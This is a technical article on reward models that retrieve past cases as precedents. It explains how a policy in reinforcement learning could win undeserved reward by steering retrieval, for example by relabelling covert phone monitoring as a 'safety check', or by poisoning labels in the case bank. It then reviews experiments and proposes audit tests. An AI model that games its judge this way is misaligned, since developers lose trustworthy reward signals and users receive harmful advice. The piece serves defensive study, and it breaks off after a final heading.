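# How a trained model can steer or poison the precedents an AI judge retrieves, and how to defend the reward

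## How a judge that retrieves past cases turns a response into a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its responses and adjusting it to make high-scoring text more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score is its reward. For some tasks, a short program can compute the score, for example by checking whether a sum is correct or a piece of code runs. No program can check whether advice to a worried parent is good, so developers often use a second language model, the judge, to read the policy's response and give a verdict that serves as the score. Some judges first look up how similar cases were decided in the past. This can bring verdicts closer to a community's own standards, but it also creates two ways for the policy to receive undeserved reward. Training can shift the policy towards wordings that retrieve lenient past cases, or wrong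 and planted entries in the store of past cases can make the verdict too favourable.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI judge as a function, R = P(X, C). X is the response or responses under review. C is the context the judge reads alongside them, which includes the instructions and criteria and sometimes examples with their evaluations. R is the verdict, which may be a score for a single response, a preference between two or a ranking of several. In the simplest judges, C is the same for every response. A typical fixed prompt instructs the judge to compare two answers impartially and not to let their order or length sway it; this one comes from the chat benchmark MT-Bench and is reprinted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In a judge that retrieves past cases, part of C changes with every response, because the response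 helps determine which cases are retrieved.

### From principles to precedents

The criteria usually take the form of written principles. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method supplies a list of them, called a constitution, with items such as a preference for the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run". Competent readers apply such principles differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models and asked five open-weight language models whether responses from real chats complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios. For two rules, one about recognising a right to equality and fair treatment and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of scenarios.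 One dissenter in five is a low bar for disagreement, but if a training run uses a single judge, the developer's choice of model will determine many rewards that the text of the rules leaves open.

He and colleagues gave models instructions on how to read the rules, modelled on the canons that courts use to interpret statutes. On the five rules with the most disagreement, these instructions generally increased agreement between the models, though only a few of them helped on one rule. Common-law courts also use *stare decisis*, the doctrine that earlier rulings constrain later ones. A judge model can do something similar if it is shown precedents, which are past cases with their facts and recorded verdicts.

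On moral questions, the argument for precedents goes beyond consistency. People who will never agree on what fairness means may still agree about a particular case, and a collection of such agreements gives the word some meaning. Caputo (2026) makes this argument in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* and describes a University of Washington group that began building such a collection. The researchers took legal questions from an internet forum and existing case studies, and asked experts which facts would change their view of a good answer. They then had a language model vary those facts to produce new cases, and asked members of the public to evaluate the results. Caputo expects a model that reasons from cases to be more predictable than one that reasons from principles, because its developers will have chosen the cases, but he does not measure this. His text dates largely from 2024, and when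 he wrote it nobody had yet used the approach to train a language model.

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design that gives cases to the model answering the user rather than to a judge. In all three models tested, short rules with illustrative cases led to less harmful output than a long safety code. Persuasive misrepresentation attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 succeeded 51% of the time with the long code in the prompt and 39% of the time with the cases. The rate was also 39% without any safety instructions, so in that test the cases avoided the harm caused by the long code but added little or no protection compared with having no instructions.

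Each stored case has a label, which is the verdict somebody once gave it. When thoughtful people disagree about a question, there is no answer key to show that a label is wrong, and the judge inherits the leanings of whoever did the labelling. Adding more cases does not settle the disagreement.

### The path from response to reward

The full loop has seven steps.

1. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response.
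2. The system joins the prompt and the response into one text, the query. A query made from the prompt alone would bring back the same cases for good and bad advice.
3. An embedding model converts the query into an embedding, a vector that represents the text, so that similar texts lie close together.
4. The retriever compares this vector, q, with the vector c of every case in the case bank, the store of past cases, and returns the k most similar. A common measure is cosine similarity, q·c / (‖q‖‖c‖), which equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge.
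5. The retrieved cases serve as precedents. Binding precedents fix the verdict, for example by majority vote among their labels. Advisory precedents are only reading matter for the judge, which can depart from them.
6. The system turns the verdict into a number. *Grad2Reward* (2026) gives a common form: the reward is w if the judge finds the criterion satisfied and 0 if it does not, where w is the weight of that criterion.
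7. The training algorithm updates the policy so that responses with high rewards become more likely.

Designs differ most at the fifth step. For example, *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies an advisory design, in which a model decides refund requests using similar past decisions for reference while the written rules remain binding.

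The last two steps belong to reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a judge model supplies the evaluations that human annotators supplied in earlier systems. He and colleagues describe Constitutional AI as doing this in two phases. First, a model criticises and revises answers using randomly drawn principles, and the developers train it on the revisions. Then the trained model writes pairs of responses, a judge picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle, and reinforcement learning uses those preferences. Other algorithms compare more than two responses at a time. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of G responses to one prompt and the judge scores each. Response i receives the advantage A_i = (r_i − mean) / std, where r_i is its reward and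 the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how far one update can move the policy and penalising it for straying from a reference model. Because the advantage depends only on differences within the group, the policy learns nothing from the judge's verdicts if all G responses earn the same reward.

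Zhang and colleagues ran such a loop, though without retrieval, on moral dilemmas from MoReBench, a benchmark in which experts wrote a list of weighted criteria for each dilemma. The reward was the weighted share of desirable criteria that a response met, minus the weighted share of undesirable ones that it triggered. GPT-5 was too expensive to run at every training step, so they trained a small judge of 1.7 billion parameters to imitate its verdicts. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on practical dilemmas and 69% of the time on questions posed within a particular ethical theory. On the practical dilemmas, training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 0.37 to 0.54 with GRPO, and to 0.67 with a variant called DAPO. The model's moral reasoning may not have improved as much as its scores, because a policy learns whatever its judge rewards, including in cases where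 the small judge's verdicts differ from GPT-5's.

In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues had expected good moral answers to be varied, but in the examples they plotted, high-reward moral answers were more tightly clustered than high-reward answers to mathematics problems. If that holds generally, training puts little pressure on a policy to look for other phrasings once it finds one the judge rewards, even if the reward comes from a weakness in the judge.

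### Case Law Grounding

The case for letting precedents decide rests largely on *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), which compared precedents with written rules directly. Its method covers the middle of the loop in three steps. Retrieval finds the 15 nearest past cases by cosine similarity, using a general-purpose embedding model from OpenAI. Selection picks out the cases that apply to the new one. Either a person does this or a language model (a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo) does, one retrieved case at a time, with the past decision in view. Synthesis then adopts the most common decision among the selected cases. If there is a tie, it uses the decision of the case nearest to the new one, and if no cases are selected, it uses the decision of the nearest retrieved case.

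Chen and Zhang tried the method on five groups. Three were Reddit communities, where the task was to keep or remove a comment, and the right answer was the moderators' actual decision. The other two were groups of crowd workers, one of people whom toxic posts had targeted and one of people who had only seen such posts. These workers rated each post's toxicity from 1 to 5, and the right answer was the group's average rating, rounded. In the comparison condition, people and models worked from the community's published guidelines or from instructions for annotators. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with using these written rules.

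| Group | People, binding precedents | People, advisory precedents | Language model, binding precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/Games | +16.0 | not significant | +32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | not significant | +23.9 |
| Toxicity, seen only | +16.7 | not significant | +23.6 |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | +19.1 | not significant | +20.8 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3, not significant | +20.0 | +10.6, not significant |

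With a language model, binding precedents gained 20.8 to 32.9 points in four of the five groups. After sorting the precedents, each participant also made a final decision that didn't have to follow the ones they had picked (middle columns). In the four groups where precedents helped, the gain was significant only when the selected precedents determined the outcome. People who read 15 relevant cases and then decided for themselves did not do significantly better than people with a list of rules.

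The table alone does not establish that a judge's precedents should bind, for three reasons. First, Chen and Zhang tested advisory precedents only with people, because 15 cases and a final decision would not fit into the language model's context window, so the advantage of binding precedents for a model judge is inferred from the results with people. Second, the samples were small, and the human result for r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch of ten comments. Third, the pattern reversed in the fifth group, r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe personal conflicts and ask who was in the wrong. Only advisory precedents brought a significant gain there. Chen and Zhang suspect that the group's lenient moderation blurs the difference between rules and cases, but they did not have the data to check. This group's subject is the closest to moral dilemmas, although the task was to moderate comments,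 not to settle the conflicts.

The number of precedents mattered less than one might expect. Accuracy levelled off at three cases in one group and at five in another, while r/Games still gained at ten. Windows of one or three cases gave erratic results. More important for a reward is that the commenters in these data had no stake in the method, and none of them wrote a comment to land near a favourable precedent.

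### The same advice in two wordings

Suppose a parent asks whether to read a teenager's messages in secret, and the policy recommends looking through the phone at night and saying nothing. The retriever returns four precedents on covert monitoring, labelled unacceptable, and one on open monitoring for safety, labelled acceptable. If the majority label decides the verdict, the response gets a reward of 0.

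Now suppose the policy presents the same advice as a safety check, writing that responsible parents carry out regular safety checks of a child's phone and that these work best unannounced. The parent will still be reading the messages in secret, but the words about safety and responsibility move the query's embedding towards the cases of open monitoring. The retriever now returns three precedents labelled acceptable and two labelled unacceptable, so the response earns a reward of 1 by majority vote.

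If the precedents were only advisory, the judge could decide either way. It might reject the response because the parents in the acceptable cases told their children about the monitoring, whereas this parent would keep it secret. Or it might follow the precedents' labels and accept the response.

GRPO then amplifies the difference. Suppose all eight responses in a group recommend secret reading, but seven do so in plain words and one describes it as a safety check. With binding precedents, the seven plain responses receive a reward of 0 and the safety check receives 1, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The safety check's advantage is therefore about +2.65, and each of the others' is about −0.38. Because all eight give the same advice, the verdicts in this group can teach the policy only the wording. This requires no plan or intention, only that one of the eight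 samples happens to use the phrase.

A rewording can rightly change which precedents the judge retrieves if it also changes the substance of the response. For example, if the second response had told the parent to inform the teenager first, the cases of open monitoring would have been the right ones to retrieve.

### Steering and poisoning

The safety-check wording is an example of steering, which means changing the wording of a response, but not its substance, so that the judge retrieves more lenient precedents. Poisoning means adding, altering or removing cases in the case bank, which biases later verdicts. If two of the four covert-monitoring cases were labelled "acceptable", the plainly worded advice would also win three to two, with no change to the response. An honest labelling error would have the same effect as a malicious edit.

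| Route | What the policy must control | In the messages example |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | The wording of its own response | Safety-check language brings in two more acceptable cases |
| Poisoning through the policy's own outputs | The text of responses that the system later stores as cases, and enough influence on the verdict to get them a lenient label | An earlier "safety check" returns as an acceptable precedent |
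| Poisoning by an outsider, or a labelling error | Nothing in the bank; its response only has to fall near the affected case | Two covert cases carry the wrong label |

The second row applies only if operators have set up the system to add judged responses to the bank. Steering doesn't require this. It can happen even when nobody has tampered with the bank and every label is defensible, so a clean audit of the stored cases does not rule it out. The routes can also reinforce one another. A single wrong label among thousands does little harm while ordinary queries don't retrieve it, but if a policy sometimes earns reward for responses close to that case, it will write more of them.

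In the usual attack on a retrieval system, an attacker plants a document and has to guess what users will ask that might bring it up. With a judge that retrieves precedents, the policy that gains from the verdict writes part of the query, and it doesn't have to guess what works because training gives it many scored trials. Steering also differs from prompt injection, which Al Masoud and colleagues list among the known threats to judges. In prompt injection, inserted text manipulates the judge into choosing the attacker's response. A steered response is ordinary advice in slightly different words and doesn't need to contain any instructions, so a person checking it for tampering could easily pass it.

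The policy controls only part of the query. The query also contains the parent's question, which keeps the search among cases about parents, children and phones. How far a response can shift the search among those cases depends partly on how much of the query it makes up, and the policy can increase that share by writing a longer response.

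## Measuring how far precedents move a verdict

A policy that rewords its response to change which precedents are retrieved gains reward only if those precedents change the verdict. When the judge must follow a majority vote of the precedents, the size of that change can be calculated by counting their labels. When the precedents are only advisory, it has to be measured. The most direct measurement so far comes from the refund experiments of Yao and colleagues, who varied the precedents' labels and facts separately. Their models decided customers' requests instead of assessing a policy's responses, but they received the same kinds of input as a reward judge: written criteria, a case to decide, and three similar cases from a database.

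### Labels and facts, varied separately

The researchers paraphrased nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules, Apple's warranty and the US tax authority's terms for penalty relief, into five or six numbered criteria each. One researcher then wrote 310 requests meant to be close calls. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times without precedents, and the 65 requests it approved one to three times became the test set. For each of these, the same researcher wrote six near-copies by changing one to five fields of the fact sheet. Three of the near-copies deserved approval and three deserved denial, according to the researcher's reading of the rules.

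In one request, a customer had bought a co-op game on Steam nine days earlier and played it for three hours before an update removed the advertised co-op mode. Steam guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours and reviews other requests at its discretion. The near-copies that merited approval differed only in playtime, which ranged from 40 to 90 minutes. Those that merited denial included one from a player banned from the game and one for a game bought 200 days earlier and played for 120 hours.

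DeepSeek decided each request under seven conditions. In six of them, the request appeared next to either its three approvable or its three deniable precedents, and those three were all labeled APPROVE, all labeled DENY, or left unlabeled. The seventh condition had no precedents. DeepSeek decided each request six times per condition, for a total of 390 decisions in each. The request and the criteria stayed the same across conditions, and the instructions told the model to apply the criteria to the request's own facts. Even so, when the Steam request appeared next to its deniable precedents, DeepSeek denied it all six times under DENY labels and approved it all six times under APPROVE labels.

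| Labels on the three precedents | Approvable precedents | Deniable precedents |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% approved | 73.6% approved |
| None | 33.1% approved | 59.2% approved |
| DENY | 5.6% approved | 28.7% approved |

Without precedents, DeepSeek approved 55.1%.

The label effect is the rise in approval from the bottom row to the top row, averaged over the two columns. The rises are 38.5 and 44.9 points, which average to +41.7 points (95% interval 31.3 to 52.0). The facts contrast comes from the middle row, where the precedents have no labels. It is −26.2 points (interval −40.0 to −12.8), meaning that approvable precedents led to fewer approvals than deniable ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, given the same materials, showed a label effect of +32.7 and a facts contrast of −21.0. The researchers tested a third model, Claude Haiku 5.5, only on policies of fictional organisations, where its label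 effect was +30.9. They did not measure its facts contrast.

### What a favourable precedent is worth

If an approval gives a reward of 1 and a denial gives 0, the approval rate equals the expected reward. In a correctly labeled bank, a response that retrieves deniable precedents sees DENY labels and is approved 28.7% of the time. Rewording the response to retrieve approvable precedents, also correctly labeled, would raise the rate by 15.4 points to 44.1%, which is still lower than the rate with no precedents. Keeping the wording but changing the labels on the deniable precedents to APPROVE would raise the rate by 44.9 points to 73.6%. In this setting, corrupting the labels increases the expected reward about three times as much as retrieving correctly labeled approvable precedents.

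The gap comes from the facts. Averaged over the two labelled rows, approvable facts lower approval by 26.3 points. An honest lenient precedent combines an approving label (+41.7) with approvable facts (−26.3), which gives the 15.4 points above. A deniable case with a false APPROVE label gets the increase from the label without the decrease from approvable facts. An auditor who searches a case bank for suspiciously flattering cases might therefore be looking in the wrong place, because a bad response gets the most help from an entry that resembles it and has an approving label. The opposite error also does great harm, since only 5.6% of requests were approved when approvable cases were wrongly marked DENY.

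These are differences between averages from nine policies, and Yao and colleagues give no interval for either gain, so the factor of three is rough. They also changed all three labels at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much effect one false label among three would have, which is the more likely accident in a real bank.

The comparison with no precedents can overstate the effect on training, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If a set of precedents made the judge equally strict with every response, the effect would cancel out. Precedents can reward a wording only if different responses in the group retrieve different ones. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, come close to testing the case where all responses share the same precedents. Their judge scored four candidate answers to a question from 1 to 10, and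 the prompt for each contained the same scored example, taken from another question. The example improved the judge's choice of the best answer by one to two percentage points, and by almost nothing once they averaged eight scores per answer. A shared reference may move all the scores together and barely change the ranking, but a judge that retrieves precedents for each response separately doesn't have this protection.

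### Near-copies carry most of the label effect

A near-copy is an unusually strong precedent. To find out how much that mattered, Yao and colleagues ran DeepSeek again on the 65 requests, once with near-copies of the request itself and once with near-copies of a different request under the same policy, called the donor. Donor precedents are related cases, much like those a case bank with few cases would return.

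| DeepSeek, change in approval (points) | Own near-copies | Donor's precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Label effect | +42.7 | +9.0 |
| Facts contrast | −29.0 | −22.3 |
| Honest approvals instead of honest denials | about +17 | about −7 |

The label effect with donor precedents had an interval from 0.0 to 16.5 and did not meet the criterion the researchers had set in advance. The facts contrast kept about three quarters of its size. The last row is calculated from other averages they report. Over all three label conditions, the contrast between approvable and deniable facts was −26.5 points for own precedents and −18.4 for donor ones. Excluding the unlabelled condition leaves about −25.3 and −16.5, and adding the label effect gives the row.

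If that figure of −7 is right, steering towards loosely related lenient precedents would backfire, because the request would compare badly with their facts and this would outweigh their approving labels. The figure has no interval, so its sign is uncertain, but a separate run also gave a negative estimate. In that run, DeepSeek decided three clear-cut cases under the same policy, all approvable or all deniable, and then decided the borderline request in the same conversation. It decided every earlier case correctly, so the cases served as honest precedents, and they were not near-copies of the request. Approval of the request was 9.4 points lower after the approvable cases than after the deniable ones, with an interval for the difference from −26.8 to 5.4.

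Donor precedents differ from near-copies in similarity and, somewhat, in the rules they rely on. Still, older work on language models makes similarity a plausible cause. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported that replacing the correct labels on examples in a prompt with random ones barely lowered accuracy. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) found that this held for randomly chosen examples but not when the examples were the nearest neighbours of the test input. In its most extreme test, one example was identical to the input but had the wrong label, and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gave that label 74% of the time.

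For a judge, the corresponding extreme is an earlier verdict on the same response it is reviewing. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this with messages from a compliance system that people had sorted into three classes. GPT-4.1 classified 167 of 219 messages correctly when it saw no earlier verdict. With a wrong earlier label attached, it switched to that label on 17 of the 167, about 10%. The prompt with the label also described the message as a repeat attempt, so the label may not account for the whole change. The 10% effect is smaller than the 40-point one, but these messages were not chosen for being close calls.

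A retriever looks for near neighbours, so the label effect on a given judge depends on how densely its bank covers the policy's responses. A bank of a few hundred varied dilemmas may behave like the donor condition. If operators store the policy's own judged responses, the bank will fill with near-copies of whatever the policy writes next.

### Cases that are not close

Yao and colleagues also gave donor precedents to 72 cases outside the selected set, mostly cases DeepSeek had always approved or always denied. The label effect on these cases was +4.0 points, which narrowly missed their significance threshold (p = 0.0504). When they grouped all the cases by how DeepSeek had decided them without precedents, the effect was −0.3 points on those it always denied and +13.1 points on those it decided inconsistently.

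This test used the weaker kind of precedent, so it doesn't show that a response the judge reliably rejects is safe from its precedents. Luna's results suggest that precedents can matter even when a case isn't close. The 65 cases were selected as close calls for DeepSeek, but many were not close for Luna, which gave the same verdict in all six tries without precedents on 45 of them. On those 45, near-copies still produced a label effect of +27.2 points, against +45.0 on the other 20. Six identical verdicts don't prove that a case is clear, since a model that approves 90% of the time would give six approvals in a row about half the time. But a few hidden close calls are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

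*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) found the same dependence on uncertainty. Temkit had twelve models answer yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with their answers. The earlier exchanges changed a model's majority answer in 15.3% of the combinations tested, and the standardised effect was more than twice as large on the items where the model's answers already varied most (0.36 against 0.15). Five earlier exchanges had as large an effect as fifty. The direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit describes a drift towards "no", but the negative scores after mostly negative histories would mean fewer noes under the paper's definition of the score.

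### Why approvable facts lower approval

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the facts contrast. The first, which they call discriminative inference, is that the model uses the precedents to see what the request lacks. For example, a customer who played for three hours stands out next to three who played for under two. The second is a contrast bias, in which good cases raise the model's standard regardless of what the request lacks.

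Model judges have shown the second kind of contrast before. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate the relevance of search passages in batches. They placed the same fairly relevant passages after either highly relevant or irrelevant ones. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller of two Llama 2 models scored those passages lower after the highly relevant ones in every batch size. The larger Llama 2 did so only in the shortest batches and tended to score them higher in the longest. The prompt contained no earlier verdicts, but the models rated each whole batch in one response, so they produced earlier verdicts of their own.

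Discriminative inference can be part of judging correctly, as when the judge detects that the secret phone check lacks the openness of the acceptable cases. It would also make steering harder. A contrast bias would penalise responses, including good ones, for the quality of their neighbours.

To test whether the precedents pushed verdicts towards the right answers, the researchers had three people judge 40 of the requests from the written policy alone and agree on a consensus. If approvable precedents exposed real defects, they should have lowered approval mainly on the requests that people would deny. The facts contrast was −23.3 points on those requests and −24.6 on the ones people would approve. With 39 usable requests, the interval for the difference runs from −25.2 to 23.5 points, so a fairly large difference could have gone undetected. But the precedents clearly moved verdicts away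 from the human answer on the requests that people would approve.

This doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a model could also move against the human consensus by giving a real difference more weight than the rules do. A decisive test would use precedents that are approvable under rules with no bearing on the request. These show nothing that the request lacks, so they should move the verdict only if the model has a contrast bias. The donor precedents came close to this by accident, but for 52 of the 65 requests, every approvable donor case relied on a rule that the request's own approvable near-copies also used.

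The contrast comes mostly from the approvable near-copies. When the database lookup returned nothing, DeepSeek approved 53.6% of requests. Unlabelled approvable near-copies lowered that rate by 22.3 points, while unlabelled deniable ones raised it by 6.7 points, an increase the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

### Binding votes and moral questions

In a binding vote, only the labels count. If three precedents decide by majority, changing all of them from denial to approval moves the verdict from certain rejection to certain acceptance, so the label effect is 100 points and the facts contrast is zero. Honest lenient precedents then help the policy exactly as much as corrupted ones. When DeepSeek used near-copies as advice, the facts offset more than half of the effect of honest approving labels. One advantage of a vote is that a single false label can change the verdict only if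 the honest labels were split two to one. Case Law Grounding falls between the two designs, because its selection step can set aside a lenient precedent whose facts don't fit.

It is unclear how much of this holds for a judge of moral advice. Yao and colleagues did not train a model, so their figures show how much a policy could gain from a favourable precedent, but not whether it would learn to exploit one. Their requests were short fact sheets with rules that decide many cases outright. Moral advice may run to several paragraphs, and a lenient precedent can differ from it in ways that no rule lists. Without a rule that singles out playtime or purchase date, the facts contrast might shrink, or it might depend on something irrelevant, such as how sympathetic the people in the precedents are.

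The evidence on moral and legal cases is thin and concerns other manipulations. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that added context made models more likely to choose an action that breaks a moral rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The added context changed the dilemma itself and included no precedents. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case and varied how sympathetically the defendant was portrayed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decision and sympathy did not, whereas professional judges in the same experiment responded to sympathy. One case and one older model can't establish a general rule, but the result gives no reason to expect precedents to have less influence in moral cases.

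Letting the judge reason before it answers may reduce the label effect. On the fictional policies, the effect fell from 55.1 to 37.5 points when DeepSeek had a thinking budget. But the thinking budget also cut approval without precedents from 54.4% to 25.0%, so part of the drop may only reflect a stricter judge with fewer close calls.

### Running the test on another judge

The design works for any advisory judge that gives a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. The version below follows Yao and colleagues, with some changes to suit a reward.

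1. Collect responses that the policy actually writes, and judge each one at least eight times without precedents. Keep the close calls, and keep a sample of responses that the judge always accepts or always rejects. Four tries are too few for this sorting: a response with a true acceptance rate of 90% has about a one-in-three chance of looking borderline. Use fresh decisions for the measurement itself.

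2. For each response, prepare three approvable and three deniable near-copies, and have people who will not see the judge's verdicts confirm which is which. On moral questions they will sometimes disagree. Leave the disputed cases out of the facts contrast, which needs a reference label, but keep them for the label effect. That compares two labels on identical facts, so it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer.

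3. Run the judge in its production prompt under the six combinations of facts and labels, without precedents, and with an empty lookup. Start a new conversation for every decision, and keep the order of the precedents the same when only the labels change. For 65 responses and six tries, the eight conditions come to 3,120 decisions.

4. Write A for the acceptance rate, with the facts first and the label second, and compute four numbers:
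   - label effect = ½ [A(approvable, approve) − A(approvable, deny) + A(deniable, approve) − A(deniable, deny)]
   - facts contrast = A(approvable, none) − A(deniable, none)
   - honest gain = A(approvable, approve) − A(deniable, deny)
   - corruption gain = A(deniable, approve) − A(deniable, deny)

5. Add conditions in which only one or two of the three labels change. They show whether the judge responds to each label in proportion or follows the majority, and so how much a single bad entry can do.

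6. Repeat the labelled conditions with precedents from other cases on the same topic. The gap between these results and those for near-copies shows how much worse the problem could become as the bank fills up.

7. Compute intervals by resampling whole topics, not single decisions, because responses to similar questions tend to move together. Fix in advance what size of effect would count as a problem. Report the gains separately for responses that people consider bad, since a lenient precedent that rescues a good response from an overly strict judge does no harm.

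8. Read a sample of the judge's reasons for details that appear only in a precedent. Yao and colleagues found such details in 48 of 2,340 decisions, a sign that the model may have decided the wrong case. Removing those decisions did not change which effects met their criteria.

The results apply only to the judge and prompt tested. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a warning to disregard earlier verdicts removed the average loss of accuracy on the compliance messages but did not reduce the shift in GPT-4.1's scores for a written summary. Fine-tuning can also change how strongly precedents affect a judge. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that models trained with examples similar to each input copied the examples' labels more blindly than models trained on a mix of similar and dissimilar ones. A small judge trained on retrieved near neighbours could therefore have a larger label effect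 than the model it started from, so it needs to be measured separately before its verdicts are used as a reward.

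## Testing whether wording alone changes which precedents are retrieved

Rewording can exploit the label effect only if it changes which precedents the judge sees. An auditor can check this before training, because the check needs only the retriever, the case bank and the same advice worded two ways.

### Where one precedent replaces another

In this example, a bank holds two cases whose embeddings are arrows of length 1 in a plane. The strict case, labelled unacceptable, points at 0 degrees, and the lenient case, labelled acceptable, points at 60 degrees. The cosine similarity of two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them. A response at 25 degrees has a similarity of 0.906 with the strict case and 0.819 with the lenient one, so a retriever that returns one precedent picks the strict case. If new wording moves the response to 35 degrees, the two scores swap and the retriever picks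 the lenient case. The old and new wordings have a similarity of cos 10° = 0.985, so a filter that compares only the two texts would find almost no difference.

The switch happens at 30 degrees, halfway between the cases. In general, a query q retrieves the strict case s ahead of the lenient case l when its margin, m = q·s − q·l, is positive. Rewording that adds a vector d to the query changes the margin by d·(s − l), which is at most ‖d‖‖s − l‖ in size. The order can't change as long as ‖d‖ is smaller than m / ‖s − l‖. In the example, m is 0.087 and ‖s − l‖ is 1, so a move of about 0.087, or 5 degrees, is enough to reach the switch. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and a much larger move at right angles to s − l would leave the order of these two cases unchanged.

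When the judge reads k precedents, the cutoff falls between the cases ranked k and k + 1. In a dense bank, many cases near the cutoff have nearly equal scores, so small changes in wording will often swap some of them. But a swap need not change the verdict. In the example of the teenager's messages, it took two swaps to turn a four-to-one vote against the advice into a three-to-two vote in its favour.

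Some systems add a second kind of boundary, a similarity threshold for each case. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system for the social network Xiaohongshu in which a retrieved case votes only if its similarity to the new post reaches that case's threshold. Cases with only implicit signs of harm get higher thresholds, so that they don't flag safe posts. If the strict case above had a threshold of 0.85, it would vote on the response at 25 degrees but not at 35. Rewording could then stop a strict precedent from voting without bringing in a lenient one. The system sends a post to human review if no case reaches its threshold. A training loop would need its own rule for such responses, because accepting them by default would reward the policy for wording that isn't close enough to any case in the bank.

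### How much of the query the policy writes

| Text used as the query | What the policy controls | Consequence for retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Nothing in a single exchange; its own earlier replies in a longer conversation | Wording can't steer, but good and bad advice get the same precedents |
| Prompt and response | A share that grows with the length of the response | The user's question keeps the search on the topic |
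| Response only | Everything | Nothing keeps the search near the user's question |
| Summary of the facts | The text that the summariser reads | Wording matters only if it survives the summary |

In a joint query, rewording the response can have more effect when the response is longer. Some embedding models average the vectors of the individual tokens. If the response supplies a share r of the tokens, and rewording shifts the response's own average by D, the average for the whole query shifts by approximately rD. If the response grew from half of the query to four fifths, the same D would shift the query's average 1.6 times as far. This is an approximation because each token's vector also depends on the surrounding text.

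Summarising a response before the search weakens the policy's control over which precedents are retrieved but doesn't remove it. Lu and colleagues reject searching with the full post because it contains too much noise, and with a pure summary because it can drop the words that make the post harmful. Their extraction model writes a core claim of about 150 to 200 words, adds fields for topic, subtopic and type of expression, and copies six to eight suspicious sentences or fragments from the post. If a judge of moral advice used this format, the copied fragments would be the policy's own words. The core claim could also repeat a flattering description, such as "safety check", if the extraction model accepted it. An auditor should therefore test the whole path from response to retrieved cases, including the summariser. The section on retrieval covers how to redesign the query.

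### Rewording as a move with a cost

How much a policy will reword its output to get a lenient precedent depends on what it loses by rewording. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this kind of problem as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule f that gives each input +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant starts with an input x and can change it to y at a cost c(x, y), so he picks the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y). Going from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so he changes a rejected input only if he can reach an accepted one at a cost below 2. Jury succeeds if her verdict on y matches the true class of x. In the paper's example, the number of books at home predicts how well a child does at school, but a school that admitted pupils on this basis would prompt parents to fill their attics with unread books.

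For a judge with precedents, x is the plainly worded response, y is the reworded one and f is the judge together with its retriever. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, rewording that turns a rejection into an acceptance raises the total reward whenever it loses less than 1 elsewhere. That loss could come from a lower score for clarity or a penalty for straying from the reference model. "Safety check" is ordinary English, so using it probably loses little.

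A builder's options here depend on the form of the cost function. Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal rules for separable costs, c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, which fit cases where each state has a cost that doesn't depend on how Contestant reached it, as with the books. For costs in general, including those that behave like ordinary distances, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard. A penalty on text to which the reference model assigns low probability looks more like a cost per wording, which is the easier case. But the builder also has to know the costs. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) covers the case where the builder doesn't know them, in which nobody can compute the equilibrium in advance.

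The analogy to strategic classification fails in two places. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) points out that strategic classification usually assumes the people being classified adapt to the rule at once. A policy adapts over many updates and sees only its scores, so the game describes what the policy could gain, but not whether training will find the wording that gains it. Hiding the rule is still weak protection, because Hardt and colleagues note that outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions, and training gives the policy a great many decisions.

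The other difference is that Contestant has a purpose to protect. A spammer who deletes the link to his malware gets past the filter, but his message no longer serves its purpose. A policy has no such reason to keep recommending secret phone checks. It can also gain approval by recommending an honest conversation, which is what the builder wants, and judging that response by the original x would be wrong. Hardt's measure of success fits a judge only while the substance of the response stays fixed, so an audit has to hold the substance fixed.

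### Evidence that query wording redirects retrieval

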